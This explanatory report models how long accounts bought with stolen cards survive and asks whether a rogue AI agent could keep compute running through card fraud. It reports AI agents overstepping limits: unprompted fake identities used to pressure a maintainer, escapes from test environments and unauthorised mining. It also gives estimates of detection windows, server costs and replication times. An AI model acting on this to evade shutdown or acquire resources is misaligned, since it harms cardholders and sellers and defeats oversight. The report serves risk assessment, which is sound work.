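| ChatPRD, many users | repeated trials and resold codes | about a year in total | tens of thousands of dollars | the company ended free trials |

Prosecutors tend to pursue large, long-running frauds, so cases like those of Ho and Parks are over-represented in the public record.

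### Measured lifetimes of advertising accounts

Advertisers pay search engines to show their ads, so an advertising account is another service that a thief can buy with a stolen card. *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud* (DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues, 2017) uses Microsoft's records to examine the advertising accounts that its search engine, Bing, shut down for fraud over two years. Near the end of that period, more than half of the new accounts opened each day were fraudulent.

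The median fraudulent account survived less than a day after it was created, and 35 per cent of shutdowns came before the account had shown an ad. Most accounts that did show ads lasted less than eight hours after the first one, and 90 per cent of shutdowns happened within four days of the first ad.

These figures are the closest available to a general distribution of how long fraudulently bought services stay usable, but they also include advertisers whom Bing shut down for deceiving its users, for example by selling miracle cures, whether or not they had paid with a stolen card. The figures leave out fraudulent accounts that Bing never caught, so they understate the typical lifetime.

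Bing could check each ad and the website behind it, and the public could complain about either. A cloud provider usually has less to inspect. Its customers may produce nothing the public can see, so it has to rely more on payment records and patterns of use. A fraudulent cloud account could therefore last longer than a fraudulent advertising account, although a provider that watches for cryptocurrency mining might catch some misuse just as quickly.

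The top 10 per cent of fraudulent advertising accounts were responsible for 80 to 90 per cent of the spending. In one three-month period, 14 accounts survived long enough to spend more than 100,000 dollars each, and 11 of them sold technical support. These 11 probably lasted because Bing did not yet ban independent technical-support ads, which made their business hard to tell from a permitted one. The biggest fraudulent advertisers also showed ads at about the same rate as honest advertisers of similar size, so a check for unusually fast activity would often miss them.

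### Domain names removed within hours

Customers normally register a domain name, or website address, for a year through a company called a registrar. Stolen cards are the most common way to pay for domain names meant for phishing and similar abuse, according to the DNS Abuse Institute's *Best Practice*. Some cardholders never notice the charge, but many dispute it.

Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (*DarkDNS*, 2024) looked for domain names that disappeared within 24 hours of registration. They confirmed about 42,000 between November 2023 and January 2024, more than half of which disappeared within six hours. Two large registrars told them privately that they remove names this early, with few exceptions, because of abuse, account suspensions or card fraud. The registrars gave no exact numbers, so the share that involved stolen cards is unknown.

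The six-hour figure covers only names that disappeared within a day, so it cannot be the typical life of a fraudulently bought name. Sommese and colleagues also found that about 555,000 new names, 10 per cent of those they detected, disappeared before the three-month study ended. Registrars probably removed most of these, but not always because of payment fraud.

Registrars seem to have rarely relied on public lists of malicious websites for the fastest removals. Only 5 per cent of the domain names deleted within a day ever appeared on the ten lists the researchers checked, and 94 per cent of those were listed after they had been deleted. The registrars must usually have acted on other evidence, possibly including their own payment checks.

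Other fraudulent purchases take much longer to find. Registrars often learn of one only when the victim complains or someone misuses the domain name, according to EuroDNS's *ICANN79*, an account by the registrar's chief legal officer. A registrar that deletes a name within five days can recover the wholesale price, but only for a limited number of names each month. EuroDNS says fraudulent registrations often exceed this limit.

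More than a dozen registrars have joined a plan for a longer refund period, perhaps 30 days, for domain names bought through payment fraud. An employee of the registrar Namecheap described the plan in an email included in Disspain's *Fwd: Outreach re: voluntary fraud grace period* (2024). The email cites the limit on refunds as the reason for the plan, but a 30-day period would also suit the timing of card disputes, since about two-thirds of Ant International's chargebacks arrived within 30 days.

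The evidence on domain names therefore suggests two groups, those that registrars remove within hours and those that may last for weeks. No study appears to have measured both groups for stolen-card purchases alone, and there seem to be no comparable figures for rented computers or software subscriptions.

### A model of competing risks

A simple model can show how much each kind of detection matters. In the model, a fraudulent account's service ends when the seller's own review finds the account, an issuer fraud report warns the seller, or a chargeback arrives, whichever happens first. Statisticians call such events competing risks.

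The following rates are invented for illustration. Seller review ends accounts at a rate of 0.30 a day, issuer warnings at 0.05 and chargebacks at 0.02. A rate of 0.30 a day means that, in any hour, the seller has a chance of about 0.30/24, or 1.25 per cent, of finding an account that is still open. If the rates stay constant and the three causes are independent, the rates add up and

mean life = 1 / (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 1 / 0.37 = 2.7 days.

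Without seller review, the total rate falls to 0.07 and the mean life rises to about 14 days.

| | With seller review | Without seller review |
|---|---|---|
| Mean life | 2.7 days | 14 days |
| Time by which half the accounts have ended | 1.9 days | 9.9 days |
| Still open after 7 days | 7.5% | 61% |
| Still open after 30 days | about 1 in 66,000 | 12% |

In the first version, seller review ends 81 per cent of the accounts (0.30/0.37), issuer warnings end 14 per cent and chargebacks end 5 per cent. If banks processed disputes twice as fast and the chargeback rate doubled to 0.04, the mean account life would fall by about three hours. Doubling the seller's rate to 0.60 would reduce it by 29 hours.

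The invented chargeback rate is plausible. In Ant's figures, 64 per cent of chargebacks arrived within 30 days, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.034 a day. Those figures cover only payments that led to a chargeback, and some fraudulent payments never do, so a lower rate for all fraudulent payments makes sense. The seller-review rate has no such support, and could be far higher at a company that watches new accounts closely or close to zero at one that does not.

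Another assumption in the model is that the seller closes the account as soon as a warning or chargeback arrives. A seller without any review of its own might act on only half of these notices, for example because it refunds the rest automatically and leaves the accounts open. The total rate would then fall to 0.035, and the mean life would double to about 29 days.

A credit ceiling limits how much the loss grows when a service lasts longer. Without a ceiling, the thief in the earlier example, who uses 10 dollars of computing an hour, would use about 650 dollars of computing on average with seller review and 3,430 without it. With a ceiling of 500 dollars, which the thief reaches after 50 hours, the averages are about 350 and 465 dollars. Ho and Parks had no such low ceiling, so every extra day of delay cost their providers thousands of dollars.

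The model can also describe a campaign in which the fraudster replaces each lost account. Suppose each replacement takes one day, roughly as it did for Parks. With seller review, the fraudster would have a working account about 73 per cent of the time (2.7 days out of every 3.7) and would need about eight accounts a month. Without review, the fraudster would have one 93 per cent of the time and would need about two a month. Faster detection therefore does not necessarily end a campaign, but it forces the fraudster to get past the checkout more often. The model does not include the seller's ability to compare new accounts with those it has closed.

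### Why the risk changes over an account's life

Constant rates keep the arithmetic simple, but they imply that an account still open on its fiftieth day is as likely to end in the next hour as it was in its first. A chargeback is very unlikely to arrive in the first hour, and normally just as unlikely after the 120-day dispute limit, while a seller's checks tend to be strictest at sign-up and during the first use.

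The risk to a subscription also rises sharply when a renewal is due. An account with deferred billing is at risk when its first large bill falls due, although Ho's AWS account stayed open after that point.

The accounts in DeBlasio and colleagues' data ended at a rate that was far from constant. More than half of those that showed ads ended within eight hours. If that rate had continued, the number still open would have halved at least every eight hours, and fewer than 1 in 4,000 would have remained after four days, but about 1 in 10 were still open then.

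The surviving accounts may have become safer as they built up a history, or they may have been harder to detect from the start. A mix of accounts that are easy and hard to detect is enough to produce the pattern, even if no account's risk ever changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten accounts last half a day on average and the rest last 22 days on average. The overall mean is still about 2.7 days, as in the first model, but half the accounts end within about 10 hours. About 1 in 40 is still open after a month, compared with 1 in 66,000 under the constant rate.

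In this example, the longer-lived tenth of accounts provides about 83 per cent of all the days of service. A seller could therefore cut the life of the typical fraudulent account from ten hours to five and hardly reduce its losses, if the accounts that last for weeks remained. To predict what a fraudster could obtain, researchers would need the full distribution of account lifetimes and the spending limit on each account.

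## Whether the window is long enough for an AI agent to obtain compute or accounts

An AI agent outside its developer's control would need computing power ("compute") for as long as it kept running. Stolen cards could supply this only if each account lasted long enough to be useful and the agent could replace accounts as sellers closed them. A human thief who loses a server bought with a stolen card can wait a week and try again, but an agent running on that server stops when the server does, unless it has already started a copy of itself elsewhere.

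### The rogue-replication argument

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that result from training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some companies keep their models' weights secret, while others publish them, and models with published weights are called open-weight models.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists what an agent would need to do to survive on its own. It would have to make money, legally or through cybercrime, and buy more compute with it. It would also have to install its weights and supporting software on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. The list omits escaping from the developer, because somebody might steal or leak the weights.

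In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, and argued that no decisive barrier prevents it. A copy that obtains more than it costs to run can pay for another copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the authorities would then have to disable every copy.

The claim that there is "no decisive barrier" is limited, because an agent might be able to get past every obstacle once but not often enough to keep running.

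AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a threshold for stronger safeguards, according to Air and colleagues. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release. These changes are poor evidence that replication is difficult, because the companies may have decided that other dangers are more urgent.

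Some people who take the scenario seriously claim only that rogue agents roughly as capable as people could hold on to some hardware. They accept that the world could keep these agents away from most of the chips AI needs, and that the agents' position would probably worsen over time. Others regard replication mainly as a warning sign, because a model that can't replicate probably can't do anything much worse by itself, and one that can might go on to improve itself.

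For the narrow version, a handful of servers would be enough.

### The case against stolen cards as a source of servers

Each new account has to get past the processor's fraud score, the issuer and sometimes 3-D Secure. If an agent passed each of three independent checks half the time, one attempt in eight would succeed.

A buyer whose payment succeeds may not get a useful machine. New AWS customers, for example, start with a GPU quota of zero. Ho and Parks persuaded providers to lift such limits, but Ho obtained almost nothing on a second attempt.

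Copies of one model also tend to behave alike. They may describe their invented businesses in similar words, install the same software and use the machines in the same way. A seller that recognises one of these accounts can search for the others, and a processor can look for the same pattern at other sellers. Stripe already traces many sign-ups at AI companies to people with several accounts. However, Air and colleagues found that copies of the same model moved their files by different methods and chose different settings.

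The agent also needs a supply of cards. If it buys them, it depends on unreliable criminal sellers and on markets that police watch and regularly close.

These obstacles matter more to an agent than to a human fraudster, who can stop for a month after a run of failures. An agent with no other hardware has to keep overcoming them because it needs a replacement before its last server is shut down.

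The best reply to the claim that the window is too short is that software can keep making attempts cheaply and without rest. PurpleUrchin ran a largely automated campaign for years, but it relied mostly on free allowances, few of which could run a large AI model for long. Payment credentials designed for agents hardly affect either side of the argument, because a rogue agent could ignore them.

### What a server costs and how long it takes to start

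In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the price of two H100s, which are powerful Nvidia GPUs, at 5 to 8 dollars an hour. Eight would cost 20 to 32 dollars an hour at the same rate. The older A100 cost 1 to 2 dollars an hour. The table shows how long 190 dollars, one of PurpleUrchin's largest known unpaid balances, would last.

| Hardware | Price per hour | Time bought with $190 | Cost of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
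| One A100 | $1–2 | 95–190 hours | $720–1,440 |
| Two H100s | $5–8 | 24–38 hours | $3,600–5,760 |
| Eight H100s | $20–32 | 6–9.5 hours | $14,400–23,040 |

Eight H100s cost 20 dollars an hour at the low end of the price range, so 190 dollars buys 9.5 hours and a month costs 14,400 dollars. The average fraudulent online debit payment in the United States, 73 dollars, would buy less than four hours.

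Starting a model takes much less time than that. Air and colleagues had AI agents copy an open-weight model with 119 gigabytes of weights onto another machine and start it there. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In another test, a smaller model copied itself across three machines in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes, including the time to break into each one.

A larger model takes longer to transfer. Eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, so the largest model they could run would have perhaps 600 gigabytes of weights. Transferring those weights would take 80 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and eight minutes over a ten-gigabit one. If the whole set-up took two hours, the agent would still have 7.5 of its 9.5 hours left.

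The usable window is therefore long enough to start even a large model, except where the seller's limits are very tight. For example, the abusive free trials that Stripe blocked at four AI companies were worth about $8 each. That would pay for 24 minutes of an eight-GPU server, which is less time than a large model would need to start.

An agent could avoid renting GPUs by running its control program on an ordinary computer and paying an AI company to run the model. In a 2026 card-theft campaign described below, a criminal spent 7,006 dollars on AI models over four weeks, or about 250 dollars a day. At that rate, 190 dollars would last 18 hours. The AI company would have much more control under this arrangement, because it receives every request and can cut off the customer at any time.

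### How many servers an agent could keep running

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts a day to open a server account with a stolen card, and one in ten succeeds. Suppose also that each account lasts 2.7 days on average, the figure from the earlier model of competing risks. The average number of servers running is then

attempts per day × success rate × mean life = 10 × 0.10 × 2.7 = 2.7.

The agent gains one server a day, and each server stays for 2.7 days, so on average it has 2.7 at once. None of these inputs was measured. The 2.7 days came from invented detection rates, and nobody has published the success rate of AI agents using stolen cards. The formula still shows what the result depends on. If the success rate fell to 1 per cent, for instance, the average would fall to 0.27, and a server would be running only about a quarter of the time.

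The estimate also leaves out the credit ceiling. At 20 dollars an hour, 2.7 days of computing costs about 1,300 dollars. If the seller stopped every account at 190 dollars, no server could last more than 9.5 hours, and the seller would catch some sooner. The average number of servers would fall from 2.7 to about 0.37.

The spending limit matters much less for a small model. On a single A100 at $1.50 an hour, $190 lasts more than five days, and the agent could keep about 2.3 servers running. As small open-weight models improve, low spending limits will give less protection, and sellers will depend more on finding fraudulent accounts quickly.

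With large servers and a low ceiling, the fraud might not pay. A working stolen card cost about 18 dollars between 2015 and 2019. If each attempt used up one card and one in ten succeeded, ten attempts a day would cost 180 dollars and yield about 177 dollars of computing. An agent with 180 dollars a day could buy about the same amount of computing without the fraud.

#### When the last server stops

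The formula assumes that something keeps making ten attempts a day. If the agent runs only on its stolen servers, the attempts end when the last server stops. A better measure of persistence is how long an agent that starts with one server takes to run out of servers.

The table gives this time for two extreme cases, both without a credit ceiling. In one, sellers find each account separately. In the other, finding any account leads to all of them being closed. In both cases, the agent makes ten attempts a day in total, at random times.

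| Success rate | Expected time until no server is left, accounts found separately | Expected time if one discovery closes all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7 days | 1.8 days |
| 10% | 14 days | 1.5 days |
| 20% | 111 days | 1.1 days |

When sellers find accounts separately, the agent lasts about two weeks on average at a 10 per cent success rate and nearly four months at 20 per cent. At the higher rate it usually has several servers and is unlikely to lose them all at once.

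The result reverses under shared detection, where finding one account exposes the others. An agent with a single account would last 2.7 days on average, but each extra account gives sellers another chance to find the whole group, so the more purchases succeed, the less time the agent lasts. Actual sellers fall between the two cases, since one company can easily compare its own accounts but may know nothing about a competitor's.

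These times also assume a constant success rate, but sellers learn from fraud that gets through. If the rate started at 10 per cent and halved every week, the agent would open only about ten accounts, with a total of 27 days of server time, even if another source of compute kept the attempts going indefinitely. It could do better by changing its methods, as human fraudsters do, so the outcome depends on whether the agent or the sellers adapt faster.

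The 2.7-day average could combine many short-lived accounts with a few long-lived ones, as in the earlier example. In that case, the long-lived tenth of accounts would provide about 2.2 of the agent's 2.7 servers. If the seller reviewed every new customer after a week and caught all the remaining fraud, the agent's total would fall to about one server.

### Accounts that leave lasting gains

A stolen server is useful only while it runs, but other accounts can be worth having even if they last only an hour, because the seller cannot undo what the customer has already done with them. An agent could use a short-lived account to send a message, publish a file or download data. Human fraudsters can also benefit from accounts that are later closed. Ho, for example, kept the cryptocurrency he had mined before AWS suspended his account.

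The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example that involved no payment. In July 2026, an agent in one of AISI's tests left accounts and other material on GitHub, along with instructions for using them. Other agents working on the same challenge later found and used them, so the accounts remained useful after the first agent had finished.

Sellers also have less reason to watch these accounts closely than to watch rented GPUs. A company that sells a 20-dollar subscription risks little more than the 20 dollars and a dispute fee, even if the customer uses the account to deceive people elsewhere. It makes sense for the company to base its spending on detection on its own possible losses, which don't include most of the harm to those people.

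An account that lasts only a few hours could therefore be enough for some purposes, but it would not keep the agent itself running, and it may leave records that help investigators. After its test, AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material the agents had left and notify the people they had contacted.

### What agents can do

In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests that measure the skills an agent would need to replicate itself. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

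The models were better at obtaining money and compute than at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. AISI used simplified versions of the tasks and thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time. For example, a simulated purchase might not include a fraud team investigating the customer the next day.

Models have since become much better at copying. In Air and colleagues' experiment, the agents first had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, which a customer renting a server would not need to do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the machine in all 36 runs in which it did not refuse the task, but started a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 runs and started a working copy in 29 of them. An open-weight model small enough to run on a single A100 GPU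 did so in 16 of 28 runs.

The Claude models copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. A rogue agent based on a secret model would first have to steal its weights or switch to another model, but one based on an open-weight model would not. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as secret models released four to seven months earlier.

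METR's latest measurements suggest that renting a server and starting a model on it is now well within an AI agent's technical reach. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A skilled person would need much less than 27 hours to rent a server and start a model on it.

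The 27-hour horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that errors in the estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 27-hour figure could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours would be long enough for the set-up.

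METR's time horizons are less informative about fraud than about software work. Its tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a program can check, and no bank or seller is trying to stop the model. The time horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time. An agent that can retry may still succeed despite that failure rate, but each failed payment gives the seller and the issuer more evidence of fraud.

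### What agents have done without instructions

An agent that can obtain resources may not try to. Air and colleagues told their own agents to replicate, but they report that, as of 2025, AISI had seen no model attempt it spontaneously in its tests.

Agents have since taken other serious actions that nobody asked for. In its July 2026 test, AISI gave several models a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times. In ten runs, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI recorded. In the most serious case, it created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

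The activity ran from 25 to 28 July before AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the safeguards that public models have. In some runs, the instructions also misled the agent into concluding that the challenge had no permitted solution. The agents were trying to complete the challenge, and none of the main behaviours AISI describes involved buying compute or copying weights.

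The test is still relevant to account fraud because the agent invented people, gave them accounts and used them to influence a stranger, without instructions to deceive anyone. A person checked its work and stopped it, much as a reviewer at a cloud company might question a new customer's request for GPUs.

Other incidents came closer to taking compute. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) describes an agent built by a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. During its training, the agent began mining cryptocurrency without permission and set off security alarms. It used machines it already had, so it did not need to pay for anything.

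In another incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and entered the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the agents' weights never left OpenAI. The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still switch them off.

An agent inside an AI company might not need to leave to get compute. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether agents could run without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a discussion of the report, Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says agents might try this because companies train models to solve problems by any means available, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

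Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man's AI assistant carried out the country's first known autonomous AI hack after being asked to book a sold-out fitness class. An agent might similarly misuse a card to get a paid service it needed for an ordinary task, with no aim of surviving or spreading. It would then need the service only for the length of the task, which could easily be less than a day.

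### AI use in card theft

Criminals already use AI agents to steal cards on a large scale. In September 2026 the security company Gambit described an attacker who used three agent systems to break into at least 27 companies and steal more than 600,000 card records (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*). A person directed the campaign with 1,951 prompts, only a few for each target. Successful break-ins usually took the agents less than a day.

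Gambit estimates that the whole campaign cost $12,000 to $18,000, or 2 to 3 cents per stolen record. Many of the cards may not work, but even if only one in a hundred did, each working card would have cost $2 to $3, compared with the $18 that one used to cost in a carding shop.

*737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports a second case, which another security company, SOCRadar, found in November 2026. The stolen data came from three payment processors. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that 400,250 of the cards had not expired and 184,965 records included the security code. The operator had used two of the agent systems that the attacker in Gambit's case used. SOCRadar had not seen the cards for sale.

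These cases weaken the argument that a rogue agent would depend on criminal suppliers, since agents can evidently steal card data themselves. They also make stolen cards look like an indirect way to get compute. An agent that can break into a payment processor might instead use stolen access keys or hacked machines and avoid the fraud checks at checkout.

In both cases a person started the campaign and set its aims, and the reports describe the theft of card data rather than purchases made with it. Neither is an example of an agent deciding for itself to pay with a stolen card. The unprompted incidents of 2026 described above involved hacking, fake identities and unauthorised mining, but no stolen cards. AI companies may have seen such purchases among their own customers, and a seller that received a chargeback for one could not easily tell that an agent had placed the order.
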